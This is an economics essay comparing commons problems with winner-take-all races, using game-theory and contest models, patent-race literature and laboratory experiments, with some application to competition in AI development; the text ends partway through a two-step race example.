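# Winner-take-all technology races and commons problems: how the incentives differ and which forms of coordination can work

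## Shared resources, races and the terms needed to compare them

A commons problem arises when many people draw on one resource and each gains from taking more, but all of them share the damage from overuse. A technology race is a competition to reach a technical goal before rivals, where reaching it first is worth more than reaching it later. The purest form is a winner-take-all race, in which the first to finish gets the whole prize. In both situations, choices that are sensible for each person can leave the group worse off than it needed to be.

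In the summer of 1951 the Canadian economist H. Scott Gordon surveyed the fishing industry of Prince Edward Island. *Building Integrated Models in Environmental and Natural Resource Economics* (Parent, Mouysset and colleagues, 2024) recounts that he found several fisheries, lobster above all, in which landings had not risen for years although the number of traps and fishermen had grown substantially. More people were dividing the same catch and each earned little, but every boat that went out could still land a share.

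Suppose that two firms each spend 40 million dollars developing the same drug, and that the patent on it is worth 100 million. One firm files for the patent a month before the other and gets it. The second firm may not sell its own working drug, so it cannot recover any of its 40 million, even though it was only a month behind.

### A few terms from game theory

Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. A party's *best reply* is the action that serves it best, given what the others are doing. If all other drivers keep to the right, for example, the best reply is to keep right too. In a *Nash equilibrium*, every party is playing a best reply, so nobody gains by changing course alone. A game can have more than one equilibrium, as when everyone could drive on the right or everyone could drive on the left. An equilibrium need not be good for the people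 in it.

An *externality* is an effect of one party's action that falls on someone else, so the first party has no reason to count it. Lueck and Miceli (2004), in *Property Law*, use the economist Ronald Coase's example of a rancher whose cattle stray onto a neighbour's land and eat the crops. Suppose the first animal earns the rancher 50 dollars, the next four earn 40, 30, 20 and 10, and any more earn nothing, while each animal eats 25 dollars' worth of crops. The rancher keeps five animals. Someone who owned both farms would stop at three, because the fourth earns 20 dollars but destroys 25 dollars' worth of crops.

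Arguments about restraint often use two games. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection. In a *stag hunt*, each side does best by matching the other's choice, whether that is restraint or defection. The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, while any one of them can leave and catch a hare alone. The pseudonymous blogger act65 (2025), in *Why AGI is not like climate change*, illustrates both games with fishing, ranking the outcomes for each player from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

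| What the two fishers do | Prisoner's dilemma (you, other) | Stag hunt (you, other) |
|---|---|---|
| Both fish sustainably | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| You fish sustainably, the other overfishes | 1, 4 | 1, 3 |
| You overfish, the other fishes sustainably | 4, 1 | 3, 1 |
| Both overfish | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, overfishing gives you 4 instead of 3 if the other fisher holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if the other fisher overfishes. The other fisher has the same incentive, so you both overfish and get 2 each, when you could have had 3 each by holding back. In the stag hunt, if the other fisher holds back, overfishing gives you only 3, while holding back gives you 4. Joint restraint and joint overfishing are both equilibria, and which one the players reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

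act65 argues that fisheries tend to move from the first game to the second as the players look further ahead. The reward for defecting shrinks because repeated seasons let those who cooperate punish those who do not, and because no one can profit from an exhausted fishery. The rankings illustrate this argument, but no one has measured them. They do show how much depends on a single number, the payoff to the party that defects alone.

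### The commons problem

Gordon (1954) developed his fieldwork into a theory in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*. He argued that most of what people call depletion or overexploitation in fisheries reflects the fact that the sea yields no economic rent. Rent here means the value of the catch left after fishermen cover all their costs, including the wages they could have earned elsewhere.

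Suppose that running a fishing boat for a season costs as much as 80 tonnes of fish will fetch, and that ten boats land 100 tonnes each. When an eleventh boat joins, the total catch rises from 1,000 to 1,045 tonnes, and every boat now lands 95. The newcomer makes a profit worth 15 tonnes of fish. But the fleet has spent the value of 80 tonnes to land only 45 more, because the other ten boats have each lost 5 tonnes. Newcomers decide whether to join based on the average catch per boat, while the fleet's gain depends on how much each new boat adds to the total. Boats therefore keep joining until the average catch falls to 80 tonnes and nobody makes a profit. Economists call this *rent dissipation*, meaning that the competitors together spend the value they are competing for.

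Complete dissipation is a limiting case. Lueck and Miceli point out that it requires a very large number of identical users, and that fishermen with lower costs than others keep some profit. These fishermen then have a reason to oppose any change to the rules.

Fourteen years later, the biologist Hardin (1968) gave the problem its more famous statement in *Tragedy of the Commons*, which describes a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps all the proceeds from selling it, a gain of nearly +1. The overgrazing causes a loss of about the same size, but all the herdsmen share it, so he bears only a fraction of −1. He therefore keeps adding animals, and so does everybody else. "Freedom in a commons brings ruin to all," Hardin concluded. He took the pasture from an 1833 pamphlet by William Forster Lloyd, and his main subject was human population growth. His essay opens with an arms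 race. Two writers on nuclear strategy had observed that the great powers were gaining military strength but losing security, and that no further technology would solve this. Hardin wanted to show that population growth had no technical solution either.

Economists have objected to his diagnosis. Karpoff (2021), in *The Tragedy of 'The Tragedy of the Commons'*, argues that the cause is rights of use that exclude nobody, not population pressure or a fixed carrying capacity. Two fishers are enough to produce the problem if they spend money to secure the best spot or reach the market first, and the fishery can lose its value while plenty of fish remain. Races can also waste a great deal without exhausting anything physical. Karpoff also quotes a 1919 explanation of why restraint by one party fails, written by two American government biologists about Alaska's salmon canneries. They wrote that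 whatever fish one canner spared for spawning, his competitors would "thankfully accept and place in cans".

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent much of her career studying how general the tragedy of the commons is. In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2009), she sorts goods by how much one person's use leaves less for others and by how hard it is to keep people out. Fisheries, forests and groundwater basins rank high on both, and she calls them common-pool resources. National defence is equally hard to withhold from anyone, but protecting one citizen takes nothing from another. In laboratory experiments, isolated and anonymous participants overharvested a common-pool resource, much as Hardin would have predicted. When the experimenters let them talk, participants took less and earned more in total, even though they had no means of enforcing what they agreed. Standard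 game theory predicts that such talk makes no difference.

Ostrom also drew on large studies of irrigation systems in Nepal, and of forests in many countries, to reject the presumption that governments always protect a resource better than its users do. Users succeed under particular conditions, which she set out elsewhere as design principles. In *Coping with the Tragedy of the Commons*, a survey of the game-theory literature, Faysse (2005) traces Hardin's error to his assumption that users could not write and apply their own rules. Hardin later narrowed his claim, writing in Econlib's *The Tragedy of the Commons* of ruin in an "unmanaged commons".

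### The race for a single prize

In economists' models of patent races, by contrast, several firms work towards the same discovery. Each can spend more to raise its chance of being first. The first collects the value of the patent, and the others lose what they have spent. In the drug example, the two firms together spent 80 million dollars on a prize worth 100 million, so they dissipated 80 per cent of it. A single firm spending 40 million would have left a surplus of 60 million, although the public might have waited longer for the drug.

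A race, like the fishing fleet, creates an externality. Each dollar that raises one firm's chance of winning lowers its rival's, and the firm has no reason to count the rival's loss. The likeness extends to the mathematics. Kotchen and Salant (2009), in *A Free Lunch in the Commons*, describe contest games as "isomorphic" to their model of a commons, meaning that the two have the same mathematical form.

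Property law covers both situations with the rule of first possession, which makes whoever first takes hold of an unowned thing its owner. Haddock's *First Possession Versus Optimal Timing* criticises the rule, but first explains its appeal, which is that it picks out one owner by asking who got there first. Lueck's *The Rule of First Possession and the Design of the Law* (1995) shows that the resulting waste depends on what the first possessor acquires. Claimants race for a resource if possession brings the entire stock, and overuse it if possession brings only a single flow from the stock, such as the fish now in the net.

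According to Lueck, the law tends to limit overuse by restricting who may enter and whether access rights can be transferred, and to limit racing by awarding the right when the claimants differ most. This presumably reduces racing because a claimant who is far behind has little reason to keep spending. The legal scholar Epstein (2020), discussing work by Oliar and Stern, describes a trade-off in when to award the right. An early award may go to someone who never finishes the job, while a late one draws too many competitors for something only one of them can have.

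Boats in a fishery also race each other, because no one owns a fish until it is caught and only one boat can catch it. But a season offers many thousands of these small prizes, and a boat that loses one will win another, while the patent race has only one prize. Most of the differences in the following table come from the number of prizes.

| Dimension | Commons problem | Winner-take-all race |
|---|---|---|
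| Yield | Divisible: each boat lands part of the catch | Indivisible: one patent, one holder |
| Payoff | Absolute: what counts is how much one lands | Relative: what counts is finishing ahead |
| Loss | Gradual: catches thin out over the seasons | Sudden: the losers' outlay becomes worthless when a rival finishes |
| Interaction | Continuing: the same users meet again next season | Ending: the finish settles the matter |
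| One party's restraint | Leaves more for the others, who may take it | Raises the rivals' chance of getting everything |

These are pure types, and real cases mix them. A fish stock can collapse abruptly, and a firm that loses a patent race may still sell a variant of the drug. The last row needs the most care because any agreement requires restraint. A canner who spares some salmon gives up part of one season's pack, while a firm that slows down in a close race may give up the whole prize. Competitors face a *shared hazard* when the technology is so dangerous that one competitor's haste can cause a disaster that harms everyone. A competitor that slows down then makes its rivals safer and also improves their chance of winning.

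### Two descriptions of competition in AI

Writers on artificial intelligence have used both the race and the commons as models. In *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, LaCroix and Mohseni (2021) ask why researchers would follow their field's many voluntary ethics codes, which take time and money to follow and which nobody enforces. Their model has 100 researchers who work in groups of up to 20. Each researcher either gives up a share of an initial endowment to follow a norm or ignores the norm and keeps that share. If too few in a group comply, everyone in it risks losing part of what they have. In their simulations, cooperation is most likely in small groups where complying takes only a small share of the endowment and the perceived risk of failure is high.

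The model in "The Tragedy of the AI Commons" does not include a race. A researcher who ignores the norm saves some money but takes no prize from anyone, so the result applies to following professional standards much more than to two companies trying to be first. Despite the paper's title, the model has no depleting resource either. LaCroix and Mohseni themselves doubt that conclusions from models of climate change or nuclear proliferation apply fully to AI.

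The essay by act65 takes the opposite view, contrasting fisheries with the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people can. Fisheries become easier to govern, the essay argues, because the stock shrinks, the players meet repeatedly and everyone can see the damage. A lead in AI does not run down with use. The most pessimistic models have only one round, and whoever arrives first stays ahead for good. A rival's progress is also largely invisible from outside. The game therefore remains a prisoner's dilemma however far ahead the players look. The essay adds humanity to the payoffs as a third party. When both developers hold back, humanity gets its best outcome, 4, while each developer gets 3 but could have had 4 by defecting alone.

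The payoff of 4 for defecting alone is the weak point, as act65 concedes, because it assumes that the winner can control what it has built. If racing makes a loss of control more likely, that payoff may be closer to 1, and the game begins to turn into a stag hunt. Developers act on what they believe about the prize, so evidence about the danger could change the game even if the technology stays the same.

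A third treatment draws little distinction between races and commons problems. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a preliminary working paper written with AI assistance, classes overgrazed commons, bank runs, arms races and AI development as one kind of coordination failure, defined by five conditions: several independent actors, choices that harm others, a private advantage in defecting, a joint loss when all defect, and difficulty of enforcement. The cases do look alike at that level of generality, but the five conditions omit the table's distinctions, including whether the prize is divisible and whether the players will meet again.

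Those distinctions affect which forms of coordination are worth trying. Communication among users, rules that users enforce themselves and limits on entry all have a track record in fisheries, forests and irrigation systems, where the yield can be divided and there is always another season. How much of that record applies when competitors want one indivisible prize and their pursuit of it may endanger people outside the race?

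## The mathematics that a race and a commons have in common

The standard equations for a fishery and a patent race differ in only one term, even though a patent, unlike a catch, cannot be divided.

Let xᵢ be party i's effort, such as days at sea or dollars of research, and let X be the total effort of all parties. Each unit of effort costs c. In a commons, the users together extract a value of F(X), and each user gets a share equal to his share of the total effort. In a contest, the parties compete for a prize worth V.

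- Payoff to a user of a commons: (xᵢ/X) · F(X) − c·xᵢ
- Payoff to a party in a lottery contest: (xᵢ/X) · V − c·xᵢ

Kotchen and Salant use the first formula. The second comes from the economist Gordon Tullock and works like a raffle in which each unit of effort is one ticket. Its *contest success function*, the formula that turns everyone's efforts into each party's chance of winning, is xᵢ/X. Leininger (2019) recounts that early theorists of rent-seeking, which means spending money to obtain a favour such as a monopoly licence, assumed that competitors would always spend the full value of the favour. Tullock criticised this assumption in 1980 and built his model to find out how much they would spend.

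A lottery contest is a commons whose total yield is fixed. An extra raffle ticket moves some of the chance of winning from the other ticket holders to the buyer without enlarging the prize, whereas an extra fishing boat usually adds something to the fleet's catch, at least until the stock is badly depleted.

The fraction xᵢ/X is a share of the yield in the first formula and a probability of winning in the second. *Rent-seeking incentives in share contests* (Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris, 2018) shows that this makes no difference if each party values its winnings in proportion to their size. A sure 50 million dollars is then worth the same as a 50% chance of 100 million. A firm that would go bankrupt without the 50 million would prefer the sure sum, so a contest for shares and a contest for the whole prize are different games for it.

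### Solving both games

A fisher who adds a day at sea earns the average yield on that day, but the extra fishing also lowers the average on all the days he was already working. With n identical users, each bears only 1/n of that loss. Kotchen and Salant's condition for equilibrium can then be rearranged into a weighted average:

((n − 1)/n) × average yield + (1/n) × marginal yield = c

The marginal yield is what one more unit of effort adds to the total. A sole owner (n = 1) stops adding effort when the marginal yield equals the cost, which is the best level for the group. As n grows, the weight shifts from the marginal yield to the average yield, and effort approaches its level in Gordon's open fishery, where nobody makes a profit.

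Suppose a simple commons yields F(X) = aX − bX². The average yield is a − bX and the marginal yield is a − 2bX. If we choose units so that a − c = 1 and b = 1, the condition gives X = n/(n + 1), while the total effort that maximizes the surplus is 1/2. The users' combined surplus is X(1 − X) = n/(n + 1)², compared with a maximum of 1/4.

In the lottery contest the average yield is V/X and the marginal yield is zero, so the condition becomes ((n − 1)/n) · V/X = c. Total spending, cX, is therefore (n − 1)/n of the prize. *Markets for Influence* (Menezes and Quiggin, 2009) gives the same result, with each party spending (n − 1)/n² of V. The parties together keep a surplus of V/n, but they could have kept almost all of V, because a single ticket would have been enough to award the prize.

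| Number of parties | Total effort in the commons (best is 0.50) | Surplus that survives in the commons | Share of the prize spent in the contest | Surplus that survives in the contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 89% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 0.83 | 56% | 80% | 20% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 33% | 90% | 10% |

In the equilibrium of a lottery contest, the two drug firms described earlier would each have spent 25 million dollars on their 100-million-dollar patent, instead of 40 million. Competitors in Tullock's model waste less than the early theorists assumed, and never more than the prize is worth, because a party that expected to lose money would do better to spend nothing (*The incidence of overdissipation in rent seeking contests*).

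Two users of this commons lose a ninth of what they could have had, while two contestants lose half. Both surpluses shrink towards zero as the number of parties grows, but when there are many parties, the surplus in the commons is nearly four times that in the contest.

The gap depends on the yield curve, however. Kotchen and Salant also work through an example based on a standard model of fish growth, in which the best total effort is about 0.48 and open access raises it to about 7.5. Solving their example for 2, 5 and 10 users gives surviving surpluses of about 57, 23 and 11 per cent, close to those of the contest, because the catch hardly responds to effort in this range. The catch peaks when effort is 1, and raising effort nearly sevenfold from there reduces it by only about a fifth, so a heavily fished stock of this kind is almost a fixed prize.

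Kotchen and Salant prove that making effort more expensive, through a tax or a rule requiring clumsier gear, can raise the profit of every user of a commons, even if the government throws the tax revenue away. Each user pays more per unit of effort but gains more from the others' cutting back. This happens when total yield falls as effort rises, but less and less steeply. In the commons of the table, the yield curves the other way, so higher costs reduce profits. The lottery contest lies on the boundary between these cases, since each party's profit is V/n² whatever effort costs. If a regulator doubled the cost of each unit of effort, the contestants would halve their efforts and spend the same amount as before.

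### Budgets, quantities and prices

All the contest figures so far assume that each party chooses a budget and expects its rivals to keep to theirs. Menezes and Quiggin argue that the equation for a contest does not justify this assumption. They treat a contest as a market in which competitors buy influence, as election candidates might be said to buy votes. Each candidate could choose how much to spend, how many votes to buy, or what price to offer per vote.

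If the candidates choose quantities, the share of the prize that they spend falls to (n − 1)/(n + 1), which for two candidates is a third instead of a half. A candidate who buys more votes raises their price, but rivals committed to buying a fixed number will pay it, so he takes no votes from them. If the candidates compete on price, a slightly higher offer wins all the votes, so even two candidates bid away the entire prize. The waste in a race therefore depends partly on what the competitors can commit to, and not only on the size of the prize and the number of competitors.

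Economists know this dependence from oligopoly, a market with a few sellers. The quadratic commons in the table has the same equations as a market in which n firms choose how much to produce and each firm's output lowers the price for all of them. The firms produce more than would maximize their joint profit, for the same reason that fishers overfish, but customers benefit from the lower price.

### A patent race with a clock

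Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979) models a race in which, unlike in a raffle, time matters. Each firm pays xᵢ at the start for a success rate hᵢ, its chance per year of making the discovery. The first firm to succeed takes the prize. H is the sum of all the firms' rates, and r is the discount rate, the rate at which money loses value the later it arrives.

The chance that nobody has succeeded by time t is e^(−Ht). Firm i's chance of succeeding in the next instant is hᵢ times the length of that instant, and a prize V received at time t is worth V·e^(−rt) today. Adding up over all possible dates gives the firm's expected payoff:

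V · hᵢ/(r + H) − xᵢ

Loury's prize is a steady income that begins on the day of discovery, and here V is its value on that day. If r goes to zero while V stays the same, the payoff becomes V · hᵢ/H − xᵢ. When a firm's success rate is proportional to its spending, this is the payoff in the lottery contest.

For any other discount rate, one can split the first term into two factors:

(hᵢ/H) · [V · H/(r + H)] − xᵢ

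The first factor is the firm's share of the total effort. The term in brackets is a yield that depends on the total effort, as F(X) does in a fishery. It rises with effort because the discovery comes sooner, and it levels off at V because the prize can't be worth more than if it arrived today. Loury's race is therefore a commons in which the firms draw on the value of an early discovery.

Suppose that the prize is worth 100 million dollars, the discount rate is 5 per cent a year, and every 8 million dollars of research buys a success rate of 10 per cent a year. The firms do best jointly if they spend 16 million in total. The discovery then takes five years on average, the prize is worth 80 million today, and the surplus is 64 million. Two rivals would spend nearly 50 million between them and make the discovery in about 19 months on average, but keep a surplus of only 43 million.

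So about 67 per cent of the attainable surplus remains with two firms, about 28 per cent with five and about 14 per cent with ten. Each share lies between the table's two figures for that number of firms. As discounting becomes negligible, the shares fall towards the contest's 50, 20 and 10 per cent. They approach the commons figures of 89, 56 and 33 per cent when research is so expensive, or the future so heavily discounted, that the project is barely worth starting.

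The main limit of the comparison with a raffle is that some research spending is worthwhile. In a pure lottery contest, all spending beyond the first ticket is wasted, so the best agreement would be to spend almost nothing. But in a research race, the first 16 million dollars more than pays for itself by bringing the discovery forward. An agreement that stopped the research would destroy more value than the race does.

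### What the equivalence theorems establish

Baye and Hoppe (2003), in *The strategic equivalence of rent-seeking, innovation, and patent-race games*, proved that Tullock's family of contests is strategically equivalent to certain innovation contests and patent races. Two games are strategically equivalent if the same choices lead to the same payoffs in both, apart from changes in the labels and the units. They then have the same equilibria, and a result proved for one holds for the other.

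In an innovation contest, every firm generates ideas and the best idea wins. If each unit of research produces one idea of random quality, every idea is equally likely to be the best, so a firm with 30 of the 100 ideas has a 30 per cent chance of winning. The raffle formula therefore follows from this model of research, without assuming that a judge draws lots.

The equivalence also covers commons problems if a contest is defined broadly enough. In *The theory of contests*, Corchón allows the size of the prize to depend on the parties' efforts. In one of his examples, people produce something together and divide the output according to a formula based on each person's work. If shares are proportional to effort, this is the commons formula from the start of the section.

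*Contest success functions* (Ewerhart, 2015) works in the other direction, from the commons to the contest. Theorists usually justify a contest success function by listing properties it should have and proving that only one formula has them all. The standard list includes independence, which means that the odds between two contestants should not change when a third drops out. Ewerhart instead treats the contest as a common-pool resource problem and derives the familiar formulas from that, including Tullock's and one in which only the difference between efforts matters. His lists of properties are particularly short when there are only two contestants.

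An alternative to the independence condition is useful because the condition can fail. Corchón gives the example of a three-team football league in which Team 1 always does better than Team 2 when they play each other. Team 3 is equally likely to lose both its matches against Team 1 or win both, and if it wins both, Team 2 finishes top of the league. Teams 1 and 2 therefore have equal chances of the title, but if Team 3 withdraws, Team 1 is certain to win. A third competitor in a technology race can also change the other two's relative chances, for instance by threatening only one of them.

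### When patent races over-invest

Loury found that, for any fixed number of firms, each invests more than would be best for them together because it ignores its rivals' losses. He also found that too many firms enter. Each additional firm makes the others cut back, but not by enough to offset its own effort, so discovery is still expected sooner while profits fall. If returns to research increase with scale at first, a limited number of firms enter and compete away all the profit. If returns diminish from the start, profits disappear only as the number of firms grows without limit.

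The two most important assumptions behind these results are that the winner's prize equals the discovery's value to society and that the losers get nothing.

Inventions often bring a higher return to society than to the investor, according to Gilbert's review of research on competition and innovation. Doraszelski (2008), in *Rent Dissipation in R&D Races*, cites case studies of 17 industrial innovations with a median return of 56 per cent a year to society and 25 per cent to the firm. In the worked example above, the two firms' 50 million dollars would be the right amount if the discovery were worth about 720 million to society, and too little if it were worth more. The race might then correct part of the underinvestment that a single firm would have left. Doraszelski also notes contrary evidence that firms surround an invention with extra patents that mainly keep others from improving on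 it.

He then relaxes the assumption that the winner takes all. His model has two firms that pay for research as they go, and the loser may earn something by imitating the winner. When the winner gets 0.23 and the loser nothing, each firm's effort is 0.1667, about twice the joint optimum of 0.0853. When imitation is free and immediate, so that both get 0.23, each firm's effort drops to 0.0726, against an optimum of 0.1290. Each firm's research now also helps its rival reach the prize, so each would rather leave the research to the other. Doraszelski proves that the firms overinvest exactly when being in the race is worth more to a firm than losing it. When it is worth less, they underinvest, and an agreement to slow down would make the problem worse.

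Doraszelski's version also shows that the equivalence depends on the model's details. Because his firms stop paying when someone succeeds, a rival's effort lowers a firm's chance of winning but also shortens the time it has to pay. Even with a discount rate of zero, his payoffs do not reduce to those of the lottery contest. In his winner-take-all example, about 88 per cent of the attainable value remains, although each firm makes twice the effort it should.

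Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Industrial Structure and the Nature of Innovative Activity*, studied firms that invest in research to lower their production costs before competing in the same market. Each firm may do less research than would be best for society, which leaves costs too high, while the industry as a whole spends too much because firms duplicate one another's work. Total research spending alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a race is bringing progress at the right speed.

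### What the equations leave out

In the lottery formula, a firm that spends $51 million against a rival's $49 million has a 51 per cent chance of winning. Many races are more *decisive*, meaning that a small lead in effort or capability raises the chance of winning by much more. In the extreme case, the higher spender always wins, and the contest is like an auction in which the losers also pay their bids.

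The models also leave out leads that build up over time. In Loury's race, firms choose their spending once, at the start, and a firm's success rate never changes. A laboratory that has worked on the problem for five years without success is no closer to the answer than one that has just started. No firm can fall behind, so none gives up or rushes to catch up. Kotchen and Salant's fishery model leaves out time in a different way. It compares settled states, in which the stock has already adjusted to the amount of fishing, and ignores the years that adjustment takes.

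Both equations also leave out the finality of a race's outcome, because they describe expected payoffs. A fishing crew's expected catch is a fair guide to what it will live on, since good and bad seasons average out. The drug firm that spends 25 million dollars on an even chance of a 100-million-dollar patent has an expected profit of 25 million, but it will end up either 75 million ahead or 25 million behind. If the patent decides who stays in the business, a firm that loses will have no second race in which to make up the loss.

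## How an all-or-nothing prize changes effort and risk-taking

In the lottery contest, a firm that spends twice as much as its rival wins two times out of three. But when two laboratories apply the same methods to a goal that both understand well, the one with twice the staff will finish first almost every time. Theorists describe such differences in decisiveness by raising each party's effort to a power m in the contest success function:

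pᵢ = xᵢ^m / Σⱼ xⱼ^m

Here pᵢ is party i's chance of winning, and the sum runs over all the parties. If m is 0, every party has the same chance regardless of effort. If m is 1, the contest is a lottery, and higher values make it more decisive.

Suppose two equal firms compete for a prize worth V. If one spends x and the other spends y, an extra dollar from the first firm raises its expected winnings by mV · x^(m−1) · y^m/(x^m + y^m)². The firm stops spending when that gain falls to one dollar. When both firms spend x, this condition becomes mV/(4x) = 1, so each firm spends mV/4 and together they spend mV/2.

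| Decisiveness (m) | Chance of winning for a firm that outspends its rival two to one | What two equal firms together spend on a 100-million-dollar patent | What they keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% | 25 million | 75 million |
| 1 | 67% | 50 million | 50 million |
| 2 | 80% | 100 million | nothing |

Spending quadruples from the first row to the last, even though the patent and the firms are the same in every row. A fishing boat's catch is roughly proportional to the days it spends at sea, so a commons behaves as if m were 1. A race can be much more decisive, with a higher m, and more spending is then wasted.

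The formula mV/2 no longer holds when m exceeds 2, because each firm would be spending more than half the prize for an even chance of winning it and would do better to spend nothing. *The incidence of overdissipation in rent seeking contests* gives the limit for n equal parties as n/(n − 1), which is 1.5 for three parties and about 1.1 for ten. In a race with many parties, total spending can therefore equal the full value of the prize even when the contest is only slightly more decisive than a lottery.

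### When the highest effort always wins

As m grows without limit, the contest becomes an all-pay auction, in which the highest spender always wins and nobody gets any money back. Such a contest has no equilibrium in which each firm settles on a fixed amount. If two firms both plan to spend 40 million dollars on the 100-million-dollar patent, either could win by adding one dollar. If one plans to spend 40 million and the other 30 million, the lower spender would do better to spend nothing. But then its rival would need only a token sum to win, and the first firm could outbid that for slightly more.

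Hillman and Samet (1987), in *Dissipation of contestable rents by small numbers of contenders*, worked out what rational competitors do instead. Each plays a *mixed strategy*, choosing an action at random with fixed probabilities. In the equilibrium with two firms, every amount between zero and 100 million is equally likely. Against such a rival, a firm that spends 70 million has a 70 per cent chance of winning a prize worth 100 million, so on average it breaks even. The same is true of any other amount in the range, so neither firm can gain by changing its strategy. The firms need not deliberately randomise, as long as neither can predict the other's budget.

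Each firm spends 50 million on average, so together they spend the full value of the patent. Hillman and Samet prove that average total spending equals the value of the prize for any number of equal competitors. When a third firm joins, all three become more cautious, and each spends less than 25 million half the time, but their average total remains 100 million. In a lottery contest, however, total spending grows with the number of firms.

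Total spending equals the value of the prize only on average, and in a single race it can be higher. If one firm spends 80 million and the other 60 million, they have spent 140 million on a patent worth 100 million, leaving the winner 20 million ahead and the loser 60 million behind. *The incidence of overdissipation in rent seeking contests* finds that spending exceeds the value of the prize in half of all such contests between two competitors, and that the proportion falls only to 44 per cent as the number of competitors grows.

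Hillman and Samet make two qualifications: competitors who dislike risk spend less, and a minimum outlay keeps some competitors out. If entering the patent race costs at least 20 million dollars, each of two firms stays out one time in five, and both stay out one time in 25.

For some years, theorists could not solve a range of contests between the lottery and the all-pay auction, so they often assumed that decisiveness was low. Ewerhart notes that there was no good economic reason for this assumption. In *The Solution to the Tullock Rent-Seeking Game*, Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1994) showed that two equal rivals choose their spending at random whenever m is above 2, and that together they spend the full value of the prize on average if they can choose any amount. Making a contest between equals more decisive therefore raises the expected waste only up to m = 2, where their combined spending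 already equals the value of the prize.

### Three ways to award a prize in the laboratory

Cason, Masters and Sheremeta (2020), in *Winner-take-all and proportional-prize contests*, tested how people respond to different rules for awarding the same prize. They recruited 144 undergraduates at Purdue University. In each round, a computer paired every student with a new anonymous opponent and gave each of them 100 francs, an experimental currency worth 2.5 US cents a franc. Each student chose an effort between 0 and 100, and an effort of e cost e²/100 francs. An effort of 50 therefore cost 25 francs and an effort of 100 cost all 100. The computer multiplied each effort by a random number to get the student's performance, and then awarded a prize of 100 francs by one of three rules:

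- The better performer took the whole prize.
- A lottery awarded the whole prize, with chances proportional to performance.
- The two students divided the prize in proportion to performance.

Every student played 20 rounds under each rule, in an order that varied between sessions. The random number lay between 0.5 and 1.5 in half the sessions and between 0 and 2 in the other half, where luck therefore mattered more. The last two columns of the table show rent dissipation, calculated from the students' average earnings.

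| Rule and amount of luck | Predicted effort | Observed effort | Predicted share of prize spent | Observed share of prize spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best performer, less luck | 70.7 | 62.4 | 100% | 87% |
| Best performer, more luck | 50.0 | 51.2 | 50% | 58% |
| Lottery, less luck | 34.6 | 51.3 | 24% | 61% |
| Lottery, more luck | 31.1 | 46.1 | 19% | 48% |
| Sharing, less luck | 34.6 | 45.2 | 24% | 46% |
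| Sharing, more luck | 31.1 | 42.4 | 19% | 42% |

As the theory predicts, students worked hardest when the better performer always won, and adding luck reduced their effort. Luck has the same effect as lower decisiveness, because a small lead in effort no longer guarantees a win. But when the prize was shared, luck reduced effort by so little that the difference could have been due to chance.

The predicted effort is the same under the lottery and the sharing rule. Students put in more effort than predicted under both rules, and about four to six units more in the lottery than under sharing. Earnings were also much less equal in the lottery. In the sessions with less luck, the standard deviation of earnings was about 50 francs in the lottery and 17 under sharing.

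The predictions assume that students care only about their average earnings, so Cason and colleagues also measured other things that might matter to them. Most students disliked risk, but this cannot explain the gap, because students who disliked risk put in less effort under every rule, and the reduction was largest in the lottery.

A more promising explanation is that people enjoy winning. In a further contest, Cason and colleagues offered a prize of zero francs, and nearly 60 per cent of the students still paid for a chance to be told that they had won. Those who paid more also put more effort into the other contests. The estimated link was 0.13 in the lottery and 0.07 under sharing, where there is no single winner, but both estimates have standard errors of 0.04, so the difference may be due to chance. The students' attitudes to inequality did not predict their effort.

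Some of the overspending may also come from the experiment's design. Cason and colleagues suggest that people may lean towards choosing numbers near the middle of a scale, which was 50 in this experiment. That could raise effort in both contests, but it does not explain why effort was higher in the lottery.

### Weak competitors drop out

In these experiments, the opponents had equal abilities and could not leave. Decisiveness has a different effect when competitors are unequal. Suppose one firm could earn 100 million dollars from a patent, while its rival has no factory and could earn only 50 million by licensing it. In an all-pay auction, the weaker firm will never spend more than 50 million, so the stronger one can guarantee itself a profit of 50 million by spending that much. In equilibrium, the weaker firm stays out half the time, and the two together spend 37.5 million on average. Two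 weak firms would have spent 50 million, so replacing one of them with a stronger competitor reduces total spending.

A lottery contest responds in the opposite way. If winning is worth A to one party and B to the other, they spend AB/(A + B) in total. Each party's share of that spending and its chance of winning are both proportional to what it stands to gain. Two weak firms would spend 25 million in total, while the unequal pair would spend 33 million. The weaker firm still has a one-in-three chance of winning, so it always has reason to spend something.

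Economists call a weak competitor's loss of motivation the *discouragement effect*. Cason and colleagues cite experiments that found it in tournaments, all-pay auctions and lottery contests. It also affects who enters. An earlier paper, *Entry into Winner-Take-All and Proportional-Prize Contests* (Cason, Masters and Sheremeta, 2010), experimentally compared a winner-take-all tournament with a contest that divided the same prize in proportion to achievement. The proportional prize attracted more entrants and produced more total achievement, mainly because it discouraged weaker entrants less. Stronger entrants performed about as well under either rule.

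Sharing the prize lowered effort in the 2020 experiment but raised total achievement in the 2010 one. The difference in participants can explain these seemingly conflicting results. An all-or-nothing prize makes equals try harder when they have to compete, but when competitors are unequal and can stay out, only the strongest take part. A technology race with two well-matched leaders and several weaker followers could show both effects at once.

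### A race in several steps

Firms that start a race as equals can become unequal during it, which Loury's model does not allow. In 1983 Fudenberg, Gilbert, Stiglitz and Tirole published *Preemption, leapfrogging and competition in patent races*, and Harris and Vickers followed with *Perfect equilibrium in a model of a race* (1985) and *Racing with uncertainty* (1987). *Preemption* means getting far enough ahead, early enough, that rivals give up. *Leapfrogging* means overtaking the leader. A short race between two firms can illustrate both.

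Suppose an invention takes two steps, and the first firm to complete both gets a patent worth $100 million. In each round the firms compete in a lottery contest, and the winner completes one step. We can solve the race by working backward from the end.

1. **Level, one step each to go.** The next round decides everything, so this is an ordinary lottery contest for 100 million. Each firm spends 25 million and expects a profit of 25 million.
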